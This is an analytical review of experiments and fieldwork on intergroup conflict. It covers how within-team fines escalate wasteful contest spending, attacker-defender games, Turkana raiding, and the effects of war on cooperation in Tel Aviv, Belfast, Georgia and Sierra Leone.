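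The fines also reduced earnings, because a 3-point fine destroys 4 points. Losses from tokens and fines together came to 869% of the equilibrium level, or about 2,170 points per team per round. The prize was worth only 2,000 points to a team on average, since one of the two teams always lost. The average player started a round with 1,000 points and finished it with about 960, so players would have been better off with no prize to fight over.

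Fines also made spending more equal within teams. The lowest spender in a team now spent 52% as much as the highest, up from 12%. In a typical team, that means the lowest spender went from buying between 25 and 60 tokens to buying between 225 and 310, about as many as a whole team of selfish players would buy.

### Why a reluctant member pays

Suppose three members of a team have each bought 250 tokens, the other team has bought 1,000, and the fourth member would rather keep the money. Another 250 tokens would raise the team's chance of winning from 750 in 1,750 (43%) to 1,000 in 2,000 (50%). The higher chance is worth about 71 points to the fourth member, but the tokens cost 250. If the member expects each teammate to spend 25 points on fining anyone who buys nothing, however, they would expect to lose 225 points in fines by keeping the money.

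| | Buys nothing | Buys 250 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Points kept** | 1,000 | 750 |
| **Average prize** | 429 | 500 |
| **Expected fine** | −225 | 0 |
| **Total with fines** | 1,204 | 1,250 |
| **Total without fines** | 1,429 | 1,250 |

Keeping the money is better than fighting by 179 points without fines, but fines make fighting better by 46 points. If everyone on both sides believes the threat of fines, nobody has to pay one, and each player averages 1,250 points a round, compared with about 1,440 if both teams had stopped at 250 tokens.

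Even a selfish teammate might profit from carrying out the threat early in the game. If the fourth member responds to a fine by buying 250 tokens in the next round, each teammate's average prize rises by 71 points, while the fine costs each of them only 25.

In the last round, fining a teammate can no longer make them spend more later, so people who fined only for that reason would have stopped. Yet punishment averaged 55.5 points in the last round, compared with 38.6 in the rounds before it. The rise is not statistically significant, but punishment would have fallen to zero if deterrence were the only motive. Some players evidently wanted to punish low spenders for what they had already done. This makes the threat of fines more effective, because a low spender who expects angry teammates to fine them even when no rounds remain has reason to buy tokens in round 20.

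High spenders fined low spenders. Members who bought more than their team's average went unpunished, even though they added to the waste.

The high spenders may have fined their teammates without caring much about winning the conflict. A member who buys no tokens gets the same prize as a teammate who buys 500, and so finishes the round 500 points ahead of that teammate. Someone who only disliked being poorer than a teammate, or who thought everyone should contribute equally, would fine the same people as someone who wanted to win. Whatever the motive, fines push the lowest spenders to spend more, which raises the average, and nothing pushes the highest spenders to spend less.

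### The same fines in a public goods game

In a public goods game, members of a group pay into a common fund, and the experimenter multiplies the money and divides it equally among them. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punish free-riders heavily even when they gain nothing by it, and punish them more the further they fall short of the group's standard. The Nottingham teams punished their low spenders in much the same way.

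Suppose each point paid into a common fund gives each of four group members 0.4 points. A member who pays in one point loses 0.6, but the four members together receive 1.6, so the group gains 0.6. Fining free-riders so that they contribute therefore makes the group richer, as long as the fining doesn't cost more than the extra contributions bring in.

In the contest, one more token also helps the buyer's team, but by less as spending rises. When both teams buy the same number of tokens *X*, another token raises the team's average prize by about 1,000/*X* points. This is 1.56 points at the 642 tokens that teams bought without fines, which is almost as good as the common fund. The break-even point is 1,000 tokens. At 1,530 tokens, another token adds only 0.65 points, so a team's last few hundred tokens cost its members more than they brought in. The rival team loses whatever the buyer's team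 gains, so each token costs the eight players one point in total.

The Nottingham researchers may overstate the contrast between their result and public goods experiments in which punishment raised total earnings. According to *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, a study of groups competing in a public goods game, the costs of punishment usually outweigh the benefits of the extra cooperation, so average earnings fall. The two settings still differ, because contributions to a common fund create wealth, which fines may then use up, while contributions to a contest are wasted. Fines enforce whatever standard group members hold each other to, including one that makes them all poorer.

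### Do cooperative people do the fighting?

The Hokkaido students who punished members of their own group most had cooperated themselves, and the Nottingham players who fined their teammates had contributed the most to the team. Perhaps the people who keep a conflict going would be the kindest when there is no conflict. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) tested part of this idea with 128 students in Barcelona in *Parochial altruism in inter-group conflicts*.

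Each student first made choices in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, including what they would do if the other player cooperated and if the other player defected. About 48% cooperated only with a cooperator, and 47% never cooperated. Another 3% cooperated whatever the other player did, and the researchers counted them with the first group as "pro-social". The students learned the results of the dilemma only after the contest, so those results could not affect how they fought.

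They then played 20 rounds of four against four, with or without fines. The winning team shared 2,000 points, half as much as in Nottingham, and fines were much cheaper, since each point spent on a fine took 10 from a teammate. A team would spend 125 points if its players were selfish, 500 if they wanted only to maximise their team's income, and 1,000 if they wanted to finish as far ahead of the other team as possible.

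Without fines, each team spent about 1,000 at first and about 500 by the end. With fines, teams spent significantly more (*p* = 0.002). Over the 20 rounds, the two teams together spent more than the prize was worth, although spending fell towards 1,000 per team by the end.

Pro-social students spent more on the contest than the others. The difference was significant without fines (*p* = 0.035) and similar in size but not significant with them (*p* = 0.144), perhaps because fines pushed selfish members to spend as well, or because there were too few teams to detect it. High spenders again fined low spenders. But the researchers didn't report whether pro-social students did more of the fining, so the experiment gives fair evidence that cooperative people fight more and only a hint that they also punish more.

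Abbink and colleagues go further and argue that the fines reveal hostility to the other team. Teams were already spending too much for their own good, they reason, so nobody who cared only about teammates would force a teammate to spend more. This argument assumes that people who fined a low spender wanted the team to spend more in total. They may instead have wanted the low spender to contribute an equal share, even if they would have preferred that everyone spend less. The low price of the fines makes this more plausible, because a high spender could close a 100-point gap with a teammate for about 10 points. Players may also have misjudged the odds, or enjoyed winning enough to find the extra spending worthwhile.

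Some other experiments found that cooperative people are more biased towards their own group, some found that they are less biased, and some found no relation. These differences probably come partly from the games, since a contest can't separate loyalty to one's own group from hostility to the other.

### When only one side can punish

In Nottingham both teams could use fines, so neither gained an advantage from them. *Costly punishment prevails in intergroup conflict* (Sääksvuori, Mappes and Puurtinen, 2011) suggests that punishment does give an advantage when only one side can use it. Members of groups that could punish prevailed over members of groups that could not, and people punished more as the competition became fiercer. In groups with no rival, the costs of punishing often cancelled the gains.

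A rough calculation with the Nottingham figures shows that fines can put a team well ahead of its rival and still leave it slightly poorer than if neither team had them. Suppose a team with fines buys 1,530 tokens and its rival, without fines, buys 642. The team with fines wins about 70% of the time and averages about 1,290 points after paying for its tokens, even before subtracting the cost of the fines. Its rival averages about 540. If neither team had fines and both bought 642 tokens, each would average about 1,360.

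Some theories of how cooperation evolved suppose that successful groups displace unsuccessful ones. If so, the outcome depends on a group's lead over its rivals, and a habit of punishing shirkers could spread from group to group while making everyone worse off. This assumes that teams don't change their spending when they meet a different kind of opponent. That assumption is crude, though the Nottingham teams reacted only weakly to their rivals.

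*Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) also found that people were more willing to punish defectors in their own group when it was competing with another group. Competition did not change how much they punished cooperators. If it had simply made people more aggressive, they would presumably have punished cooperators more too.

Competition between groups does not have to be wasteful, however. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, groups competed in a public goods game, where cooperating creates wealth, and average earnings rose. They rose even though the experimenters formed new groups in every round. *Selfless behaviour brings success for all* (2011), an account of the research by Sääksvuori and his colleagues, suggests having villages compete to save the most energy. Pressure on a neighbour who leaves the lights on would then help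 both villages.

Punishment also does not always increase cooperation within a group. In online experiments with 647 and 272 people in Britain, players could attack the other group for their own profit as well as make sacrifices for their own group. Many attacked for profit, and few made sacrifices. Players could pay to punish teammates, but this did little to stop these attacks or increase cooperation. Fines may work best when a teammate's failure is easy to recognise. In Nottingham, players only had to judge how many tokens a teammate had bought. A player who raids the other group for private gain may be harder to judge, because that player is selfish but not idle.

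### Cowards among the Turkana

The Turkana are nomadic herders in East Africa with no central political authority. Their men sometimes raid neighbouring peoples for livestock. A large raid brings together around 300 warriors from many settlements, and each has about a 1% chance of being killed. The raiders bring home an average of 11 cattle each. A man who hangs back is safer and can still hope for a share, and if the raid also deters the enemy, the whole community benefits, including the men who did not fight.

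Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied 88 recent raids to find out why so many men fight in spite of this. Most warriors in a raid are not related and don't deal with one another day to day, so family feeling and the hope of returned favours can't explain much. Some men desert or act like cowards, and Mathew and Boyd report that the community punishes them with penalties ranging from criticism to fines and group beatings. This is similar to the threat in the Nottingham contest, but the stakes are far higher and the punishers include people who were not on the raid.

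The Turkana evidence shows that such punishment exists outside the laboratory, but not how many men would have stayed at home without it. The paper's *Supporting Information* describes nine and a half months of fieldwork by Mathew, who recruited nomadic men in a town because the risk of raids made the surrounding settlements too dangerous. Her details of the raids presumably come from these men, who may have preferred to remember cowards being punished as they deserved.

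Critics have also offered a simpler explanation, that warriors punish a coward because he endangers them and raid because it brings them status and cattle. If that is right, much of the fighting and punishing benefits the warriors who do it, and the Turkana are a poor parallel to Nottingham players who fined a teammate in the last round for no gain. But the two explanations are compatible, since a community can impose a penalty that also benefits the warriors.

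The Turkana may also be unusual. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, the most common kind of warfare in small-scale societies is a surprise raid by volunteers, who often drop out before it begins. A few enthusiasts do much of the fighting. Among 137 Yanomamo men in Venezuela who had taken part in a killing, 60% had done so only once, while a handful had taken part in more than ten. This pattern looks more like the Nottingham teams without fines, where one or two members bought most of the tokens. Punishment may matter most when a raid needs hundreds of men, more than would volunteer.

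## Attackers and defenders

In a Turkana raid, one side wants to take cattle and the other wants to keep its own. The Nottingham contest did not separate attack from defense, because every token bought to win the prize also helped stop the other team from winning it. In an attacker-defender contest, one side can gain by attacking and the other can only keep what it has, so experimenters can measure spending on attack and defense separately. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2016), in *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, ran such a contest with 276 people in 46 pairs of three-member teams.

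Every player received 20 points and decided how many to put into their team's pool, without knowing what the others were contributing. Points put into a pool were not returned. If the attackers' pool was larger than the defenders', the attackers took all the defenders' remaining points and divided them equally. If the defenders' pool was at least as large, everyone on both sides kept their remaining points. The instructions referred to the teams only as groups A and B and to the contributions only as "investments".

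Suppose the three attackers pay 10, 8 and 0 points, and the three defenders pay 5 each. The attackers win by 18 to 15 and divide the defenders' remaining 45 points. The last column shows what would have happened if one defender had paid 8.

| | Paid | Finishes with | If one defender had paid 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First attacker** | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| **Second attacker** | 8 | 27 | 12 |
| **Third attacker** | 0 | 35 | 20 |
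| **Each defender** | 5 | 0 | 15 (12 for the one who paid 8) |

If one defender had contributed three more points, the team would have saved 42 points. The attacker who contributed nothing does better than the other two attackers, whether the attack succeeds or fails.

### Why neither side can settle on a number

The problem is easiest to see if each team is a single player with 60 points. If the defender pays nothing, the attacker can take all 60 for 1 point. A defender who expects an attack of 1 should pay 1, because the defender wins ties, and an attacker who expects this should pay 2. The two outbid each other until the defender pays 30. The attacker would then have to pay 31 to take the 30 that are left, and so should not attack. But a defender who expects no attack should go back to paying nothing. For any pair of fixed amounts, at least one side would gain by changing its own.

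The only Nash equilibrium is therefore a mixed strategy, in which each side varies its amount at random, with probabilities that give the other side nothing to exploit. If the defenders pay *y*, their average earnings are

(60 − *y*) × (chance that the attackers pay *y* or less)

Defenders will be willing to vary their payment *y* only if every amount they use leaves them with the same number of points on average. De Dreu and colleagues calculate that neither team should ever pay more than 38. Paying 38 makes the defenders safe and leaves them with 22, so paying nothing must also leave them with about 22 on average. Defenders who pay nothing keep their 60 points only if the attackers also pay nothing, so the attackers must do so about 37% of the time. In this equilibrium, attackers pay an average of 5.4 points each and defenders 7.25, and 37.5% of attacks succeed.

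Players who decide separately can also rely on their teammates to contribute. In the equilibrium for three separate players on each side, each attacker contributes nothing 53% of the time. Each defender almost always contributes something, most often a single point. Attackers win 32% of rounds in this equilibrium.

### What the players paid

In the ordinary rounds, defenders paid more than attackers, and only 22.5% of attacks succeeded. De Dreu and colleagues report that attackers paid 2.4 points less than the equilibrium and defenders 0.9 points more, which implies that attackers paid about 7.7 points per player and defenders about 10.6.

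Their comparison with the equilibrium seems to mix up players and teams. They used equilibrium averages of 10.15 points for attackers and 9.77 for defenders, but the probabilities they list give only 3.4 points per attacker and 3.3 per defender. The averages they used are about three times as large, so they must be team totals. The players' earnings confirm that they did pay a lot. In the ordinary rounds of the first experiment, defenders finished with 7.6 points on average. They would have finished with about 13 if they had paid only 3 points and survived three quarters of the time.

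Both sides therefore spent much more than selfish players would. *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* reports later experiments with this kind of contest, in which attackers and defenders also spent more than predicted. Its figures imply a prediction of 5.41 points per attacker, the same as the 2016 figure for a team acting as one player.

De Dreu and colleagues then changed the rules in two ways. In the first experiment, with 24 pairs of teams, players could fine their teammates in some rounds, paying 1 point for every 3 they took away. In the second, with 22 pairs, teammates in some rounds decided one after another in random order, and each saw what the earlier ones had paid.

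| Change | Attackers who paid nothing | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Fines within the team** | from 23% to 13% | about 24%, no reliable change |
| **Deciding one after another** | from 31% to 23% | from 20% to 35% |

Very few defenders contributed nothing under any of the rules. Fines made attackers contribute more but had no reliable effect on defenders. Attackers mostly fined teammates who had contributed little, as the Nottingham teams did, while defenders rarely fined anyone and fined low and high contributors equally often. Attackers did not win more often despite spending more. Average earnings seem to have fallen on both sides, even before subtracting the cost of the fines, though the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.081).

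Attackers succeeded nearly twice as often when they decided in turn (*p* = 0.023). De Dreu and colleagues conclude that attacks usually fail because attackers coordinate badly, not because they are unwilling to pay. The first experiment supports fairly well the claim that attackers are willing to pay. The evidence that poor coordination is the cause is weaker, because attackers may also have paid a little more when they decided in turn, and an experiment with 22 pairs of teams could easily miss that.

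The stakes were also low. Players earned an average of €3.62 on top of a €10 fee, and the laboratory's policy was to reward both groups equally. If the players knew about the policy, they had less reason to care who won.

De Dreu and colleagues compare their attackers' success rate with that of predators that hunt in groups (33%), hostile company takeovers (40%) and states that want to change the status quo (28%). The 28% is the midpoint of a range from 18% to 38%, depending on how one counts disputes with an unclear outcome, and most of the failures were stalemates. It is hard to learn much about coordination from these comparisons, because a state or a wolf pack can choose when and whom to attack.

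### Why defenders find it easier to act together

An attacker who contributes nothing keeps 20 points if the attack fails and gets a full share of the winnings if it succeeds. A defender who contributes nothing also benefits if the defence holds, but loses everything with the rest of the group if it fails. De Dreu and Gross (2019), in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, argue that this shared fate brings the interests of individual defenders closer to those of their group.

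Attackers also have a harder timing problem than defenders, who can do fairly well by contributing about the same amount every round. In the ordinary rounds, the three attackers contributed a total of about 23 points on average and the defenders about 32, so an average attack loses to an average defence. If all the attackers contributed nothing in one round and twice as much as usual in the next, their 46 points would beat the same defence. But they all have to choose the same round. If one attacker saves up for the third round and another for the fourth, both attacks fail. Attackers who decide in turn can join in after a teammate has contributed a lot and hold back after one has contributed little.

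Results from one-on-one contests fit this explanation, since an attacker who fights alone has nobody to coordinate with. In De Dreu and Gross's contests between individuals, about 34% of attacks succeeded, close to the 35% for teams that decided in turn and well above the rate for teams that decided simultaneously. De Dreu and colleagues also found that attacking teams won more often when their members' payments within a round were more similar, but the correlation was only 0.30, so many attacks must have failed for other reasons.

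In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans*, Zhang, Gross and colleagues (2019) gave the hormone oxytocin or a placebo to 480 men who played an attacker-defender contest in teams. Those given oxytocin contributed less to attacks but coordinated them better. This is further evidence that willingness to attack is separate from skill in coordinating attacks.

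Being attacked may also create loyalty. Players in the 2016 contest rated how much they had felt part of their group, and defenders gave higher ratings than attackers. Defenders felt closer to their teammates the more the attackers had spent (a correlation of 0.62), and teams whose members felt closer spent more on defence. Among attackers, feeling closer went with less spending. These correlations come from only 24 pairs of teams, and the players gave their ratings after the contest. They still suggest that some of the loyalty in conflicts results from the threat, so it may not explain why the conflict began.

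### Greed, fear and the rules of the game

De Dreu and Gross argue that attack and defence have different motives. They think people attack in the hope of gain, after some deliberation, and that overconfidence and a sense of superiority make attacking easier. They think people defend more spontaneously, out of fear of loss, and that defenders are quick to suspect hostile intentions.

Several experiments with individuals found differences between attackers and defenders. Attackers took longer to decide. Doing mentally tiring tasks beforehand made attackers more aggressive but did not change how defenders behaved. Stimulation that disrupted a brain region involved in self-control also made attackers invest more often, with no effect on defenders. People who cared more about others spent less on attack, but about as much on defence as people who cared less.

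De Dreu and Gross also point out that people spend less on attack than on defence, which they attribute to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. This is much weaker evidence than the finding about people who care for others, which compares people in the same role. The rules of the game would lead defenders to spend more even without loss aversion. In the equilibrium where each team acts as one player, defenders spend 34% more than attackers, and in the 2016 experiments they spent about 37% more.

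In a commentary published with De Dreu and Gross's article, the political scientists Talbot Andrews, Leonie Huddy and colleagues object that in real conflicts both sides usually see themselves as defenders. They say leaders encourage this, as the American government did when it justified invading Iraq with specious or mistaken claims about nuclear weapons and links to al-Qaeda. De Dreu and Gross partly agree, and give examples of propaganda that presented an attack as defence. But if most soldiers on the attacking side think they are defending their country, we can learn little about their motives from the difference between attackers and defenders in the laboratory.

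Andrews and colleagues also argue that the theory leaves out anger. De Dreu and Gross associate defence with anxiety and avoidance, but people who identify strongly with a threatened group and think it can win often respond with anger, which makes them want to act.

In another commentary, *Reasons to strike first* (2019), Buckner and Glowacki dispute that attackers usually fail. They point to small-scale societies, where attackers generally do much better than the model predicts because they choose the time and place. These attackers usually ambush their victims and withdraw if they meet resistance. Chimpanzees do something similar. The Ngogo community in Uganda outnumbers its victims by about ten to one when it attacks, and it has both the highest known rate of killing members of other groups and the lowest rate of losing its own.

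Buckner and Glowacki also cite records of 238 deadly incidents in 44 South American societies. An attacker died in only 5 of them. This shows how safe attacking can be, but not how often it succeeds, because a raiding party that turns back when the village is awake kills no one and so isn't counted. The incidents include duels and homicides as well as raids.

Their argument fits De Dreu and Gross's theory better than it may seem. When pairs of people played 40 rounds as attacker and defender, attackers who struck after a few rounds of weak defence earned more. A raid on a sleeping village is a much more extreme case of attacking when defence is weak. The 2016 experiments probably make attack look harder than it is in societies where people can wait for a good opportunity and hide their preparations.

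Attackers also want to be unpredictable, while defenders want to follow what attackers have been doing. *Offensive unpredictability and defensive tracking in intergroup conflict show sex-differentiated patterns* reports an experiment in which these patterns differed between all-male and all-female teams of three over 24 rounds. De Dreu and colleagues had found no reliable relation between the number of men in a team and how much it spent or how often it won.

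### People spend more against their own side

In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) found that people attacked insiders harder than outsiders. They had expected the opposite, which is what would happen if hostility to outsiders drove people to attack. People from 51 countries played a one-on-one attacker-defender contest online. Each player had 10 units, and each unit was worth a minute of average wages. In each role, every participant made one decision against a compatriot, 25 against people from other countries and one against someone whose country they didn't know.

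Participants spent about 0.35 of a unit more on attacking a compatriot than on attacking other opponents, and about 0.28 more on defending against a compatriot. The difference is small, but it went in the same direction in all 51 countries. Participants also spent less against opponents from more distant countries. They were no more likely to attack a compatriot than another opponent, so the effect is on how much they spent.

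Because the foreigners in the online experiment were not enemies, Romano and colleagues repeated the contest with 552 people in Kenya, some of them from the Luo and Kikuyu communities, which have a history of violence between them. Participants again spent more on defence against their own group than against outsiders (*p* = 0.036). They spent about the same on attacking either group (*p* = 0.59), and a history of conflict made no difference. In two further experiments in Britain, participants also spent about the same on attacking either group, but the extra defence against compatriots was significant in only one.

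In the second British experiment, 400 people also played a trust game, in which one player sends money that the experimenter triples and the other decides how much to return. They trusted compatriots more than foreigners and returned more to them, but they also attacked compatriots harder. How much more people trusted compatriots, or how much more generous they were to them, did not predict how much harder they fought them. Romano and colleagues suggest that people see fellow group members both as partners and as rivals for scarce resources.

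Everyone in these experiments played alone, so the results don't rule out hostility between groups in contests where teammates benefit from an attack. But they make it hard to regard attack as simply the opposite of favouring insiders.

Scarcity may also affect attacks on other groups. In the *Environmental stress* experiments, attackers spent 7.8 points when their environment was predictable and 11.0 when it was not, while defenders' spending hardly changed. The change in incentives could not fully explain this increase. So insecurity about their own resources can lead people to attack even when the target poses no threat.

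### Striking first out of fear

Attackers in these contests have nothing to fear from defenders, who can't hit back. In many conflicts both sides can strike, and someone who wants only to be left alone may attack to avoid being attacked. Suppose, for example, that striking uses up 1 point, a player who is struck loses 10, and whoever strikes first disarms the other. A player then does better on average by striking if they think the chance of being struck is more than one in ten. Each player can see that the other has the same incentive, which gives both more reason to be suspicious. Two people who would both prefer peace may therefore race to strike first. De Dreu and Gross warn that such a strike can also provoke retaliation and so confirm the fear behind it, citing work that includes a 2013 experiment on preemptive strikes by Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi.

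*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a preemptive strike game with 176 participants in minimal groups, which are based on arbitrary labels. An attack cost the attacker a little and the victim more. A spiteful player would attack even a target who could not strike back, but a frightened player would have no reason to. The study confirmed an earlier finding that people attacked out of fear and not out of spite. They also attacked members of their own group as often as outsiders. The labels therefore did not make outsiders seem more dangerous, though the result might be different for groups with a history of violence.

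Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015), in *What Makes People Go to War?*, studied the same question with groups in conflict. They found that the wish to protect one's own group led people to harm the other group both in response to an attack and before one. When the experimenters removed the threat from the other group, aggression fell substantially, "leading to full peace". This suggests that, at least in this experiment, participants had little wish to harm the other group for its own sake.

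By contrast, making an attack profitable for the group may not be enough to provoke hostility. Aggression against other groups rarely appears in economic games, and *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* reports an attempt to provoke it with a cue that attacking the other group would benefit one's own. The cue made no reliable difference.

It is less clear whether groups are more fearful than individuals, because none of these experiments compared the fear of a group with that of a person alone. People in the preemptive strike game decided alone, and the experiment tested only whether the opponent's group mattered. Defenders became more attached to their teammates as the threat grew, which could make a group fight harder than a frightened individual would. If Andrews and colleagues are right, fear is also more likely to turn into anger in a group, especially one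 that expects to win. Neither effect would mean that group members are more afraid to begin with.

### How much of the spending was defence

In a symmetric contest, an economist sees only one kind of spending and may attribute everything above the selfish prediction to hostility. The 2016 contest shows how large this mistake could be. In the ordinary rounds, one attacker and one defender together spent about 18.4 points. The table divides this total using the equilibrium for teams that act as one player. The division is a rough calculation from the figures of De Dreu and colleagues, who do not make it themselves.

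| Spending | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence, up to the selfish prediction** | 7.25 | 39% |
| **Defence above the prediction** | 3.4 | 18% |
| **Attack, up to the selfish prediction** | 5.4 | 29% |
| **Attack above the prediction** | 2.3 | 13% |

Defenders, who could not take anything from the other side, did about 58% of the spending. Another 29% is what a selfish and well-organised team would spend on attack. The remaining 13% is the best candidate for hostility, but joy of winning, loyalty or mistakes could explain some or all of it. They could also explain the defenders' extra spending, which need not come from fear.

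The 13% could be too high or too low. Because defenders spent more than the equilibrium amount, attackers who cared only about money should probably have spent less than 5.4 points, so other motives would explain more of the attack. Hostility can't account for more than the 42% that attackers spent, unless defenders also wanted to spite them.

These shares come from a contest in which only the attackers could take the other side's points. In the Nottingham lottery, neither team could take the other's points, so defence probably explains less of the overspending there. Where both sides can take points from each other, the correction may need to be larger than 58%, because some attacks would be meant to prevent an attack by the other side.

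## After war and amid ethnic hostility: field experiments

Players in a laboratory contest can lose only a few euros, so to study the effects of real danger, researchers have run similar games with people who were living through a war or had survived one. Ayelet Gneezy, a marketing professor, had run some games in a retirement community in Tel Aviv and planned to repeat them after the next terrorist attack. About nine months later, in 2006, Israel and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah went to war for 34 days. Gneezy returned during the fighting and recruited new volunteers, all too old to be called up by the army. She and the anthropologist Daniel Fessler then compared the volunteers' choices with those made before the war and a year after it.

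### What changed in Tel Aviv

The volunteers played either the ultimatum game or the trust game in pairs. Live Science's *War's Cost*, a news article for which Fessler was interviewed, reports that in peacetime about 12% of responders in the ultimatum game rejected an offer of 30% of the pot, while during the war 40% did.

In the trust game, peacetime players returned about the same proportion of the money however much the other player had sent. Wartime players returned half of the tripled sum to someone who sent the whole stake, so both players finished with one and a half times the stake. They returned about 25% to someone who sent only a few dollars, so that sender lost money.

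War therefore seems to have made people harsher towards stingy behaviour and more willing to reward generosity. Spite or stress could explain the rejected offers, but not the larger repayments.

The opening offers did not change reliably in either game, which is a little surprising. Suppose the pot is 100. A proposer who tried to keep 70 would earn about 62 on average in peacetime, when 12% of responders refused, but only 42 in wartime, when 40% refused. An even split earns 50 if everyone accepts it, so proposers who expected responders to be stricter in wartime should have offered more. Perhaps they didn't expect it.

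This comparison over time can rule out a steady trend, because behaviour a year after the war was much the same as before it. It can't separate the effects of fear, anger, constant news and disrupted routines, which all arrived together. The volunteers also differed, and people who agree to take part during a war may not be the same sort of people who agree in peacetime. There was also no comparison group of Israelis unaffected by the war.

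The experiment provides even less evidence about group bias, because everyone played with someone of the same ethnic group from the same housing facility. The volunteers may have become stricter with insiders in particular or with everybody. Fessler left open whether war makes people care more about cooperation or just more about rules.

### Riots in Belfast

*Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* (Silva and Mace, 2015) also compared people before, during and after a conflict, but included both sides of it. In December 2012, Belfast City Council voted to fly the Union flag on 18 days a year instead of every day. Protestant protests grew into months of riots, in which buses were set on fire and 157 police officers were injured. Silva and Mace had surveyed two neighbourhoods in May 2012. They went back in January 2013, during the riots, and again that May and June.

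Residents who answered a questionnaire received five £1 coins. The interviewer then brought out a collection box for the nearest Catholic primary school, the nearest Protestant one, or the charity Save the Children, and the resident could donate any number of the coins. Residents did not know that this was part of an experiment.

During the riots, people's donations to their own side's school fell by about £1.23, although this drop is only marginally significant (*p* < 0.1). If conflict makes people more devoted to their own side, these donations should have risen. Total donations to the three causes fell by about £1.03. After the riots, donations to people's own side's school rose again by about £1. Residents who felt more threatened by the other side gave its school about £1 less than other residents did, but they gave no more to their own.

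These results conflict with those from Tel Aviv less than they first appear to. Rejecting an offer or repaying a gift responds to what someone else did, but dropping coins in a box is unprompted, and unprompted choices didn't change in Tel Aviv either. Danger may make people enforce cooperation more strictly without making them more generous. Silva and Mace suggest another reason, that solidarity may not give a group much advantage in disputes over flags, schools and housing. Their samples were small. Only 49 residents took part before the riots, divided among three boxes, and in the last round about 8% of the doors they knocked on led to a completed questionnaire.

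### Equality among insiders in Georgia and Sierra Leone

Bauer, Cassar and colleagues (2014), in *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases*, compared people who lived through the same war but suffered differently. In Georgia, they tested 543 children aged 3 to 12 six months after the week-long war with Russia over South Ossetia. In Sierra Leone, they tested 586 adults in 21 villages about a decade after a civil war that killed more than 50,000 civilians.

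They measured exposure with a few questions. About a third of the Georgian children had not seen or heard any fighting, had not seen a soldier or an injured person, and had no injured relative. Another 44% had some such experience, and the remaining 24% had also lost their homes and were still displaced. Teachers' reports agreed fairly well with the children's. In Sierra Leone, they asked whether anyone in the household had been killed and whether anyone had been injured or maimed. Of the adults, 45% answered no to both questions and 22% answered yes to both.

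Each person then made some choices about tokens for themselves and an anonymous partner. Two of the choices matter most here.

| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing game** | 10 each | 15 for the chooser, 5 for the partner |
| **Envy game** | 10 each | 13 for the chooser, 16 for the partner |

Ten tokens were worth about a day's average income. The children chose between prizes in the same pattern. In the sharing game, they could choose one prize each, or two for themselves and none for their partner. In the envy game, they could choose one each, or two for themselves and three for their partner.

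A selfish person takes the unequal option in both games. Someone who picks the equal option in the sharing game gives up 5 tokens so that the partner gets 5 more. In the envy game, the equal option costs the chooser 3 tokens and the partner 6, so the game is a rough test of hostility towards the partner as well as of a taste for equality.

Participants were randomly paired with an insider (from the same classroom or village) or an outsider (from another Georgian school or a distant village). The next table compares how many of the people least and most affected by the war chose the equal option, among those who were between 7 and about 20 during the war. The outsider figures for the envy game are calculated from the gaps between insiders and outsiders that Bauer and colleagues report.

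| | Insider partner | Outsider partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing game, Georgia** | 49% → 68% | 51% → 32% |
| **Sharing game, Sierra Leone** | 32% → 57% | no reliable change |
| **Envy game, Georgia** | 25% → 58% | 43% → 32% |
| **Envy game, Sierra Leone** | 16% → 43% | 36% → 18% |

People who had suffered more from the war were no more hostile to outsiders in these games, and if anything fewer of them paid to make an outsider poorer. In Georgia they also shared less with outsiders, although this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). Overall, they appear to have become more indifferent to outsiders, less willing to pay either to help or to harm them.

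The big changes were in how people treated insiders. Those most affected by war shared more with classmates and fellow villagers, but they also more often gave up some of their own reward to keep them from getting ahead. When a Georgian child chose the equal option in the envy game, the child and a classmate got two prizes between them instead of five. One girl who chose it explained afterwards that people sometimes fight if one has more than the other.

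Some of this may be meanness. Across the two games, the share of people who always chose the option that left the insider with least rose from 16% to 24% in Georgia and from 11% to 19% in Sierra Leone. The share who always chose equality rose much more, from 9% to 34% in Georgia and from 5% to 24% in Sierra Leone. The samples are small. The Sierra Leonean percentages for insiders come from 58 people, only about 21 of them in the most affected group.

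The effect of war depended on age, and children between 3 and 6 showed none. Among people in Sierra Leone who had been under about 20 during the war, the most affected chose equality with insiders more often than the least affected, by 26 percentage points in the sharing game and 31 in the envy game. Among those who had been older, the differences were 17 and 4. Bauer and colleagues conclude that war has a lasting effect on people who experience it between middle childhood and early adulthood. But the evidence for the lower and upper age limits comes from different countries, the 17-point difference in the older group isn't negligible, and Bauer and colleagues concede that a cut-off of 21 fits almost as well as 20.

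These outsiders were strangers rather than enemies. Georgian children could not take prizes from Russian children, and the villagers never dealt with former rebels, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have treated the people who had hurt them. Silva and Mace similarly object that games about classrooms and distant villages reveal little about groups with a history of violence.

### Who suffers and who is left to ask

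Comparing people who suffered more from a war with people who suffered less is informative only if the two groups were alike beforehand, and there are good reasons to think they roughly were. In Georgia, aircraft, artillery and tanks caused most of the destruction, the soldiers didn't know the local people, and nobody had fled in advance. In Sierra Leone, large household surveys had found no sign that attackers picked victims by ethnicity, religion or education. Bauer and colleagues also found that age, family size and other measured traits did not predict who suffered, and that the pattern held among neighbours in the same village.

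None of this accounts for unmeasured traits. Many Sierra Leonean communities organised and paid for their own fighting groups against the rebels. A family with a strong sense of duty to its village may have sent more men to fight and lost more of them, but it would have been loyal to fellow villagers even without the war. The stronger results among people who were children at the time partly address this concern, since attackers had less reason to single children out, but those children could still have grown up in public-spirited households.

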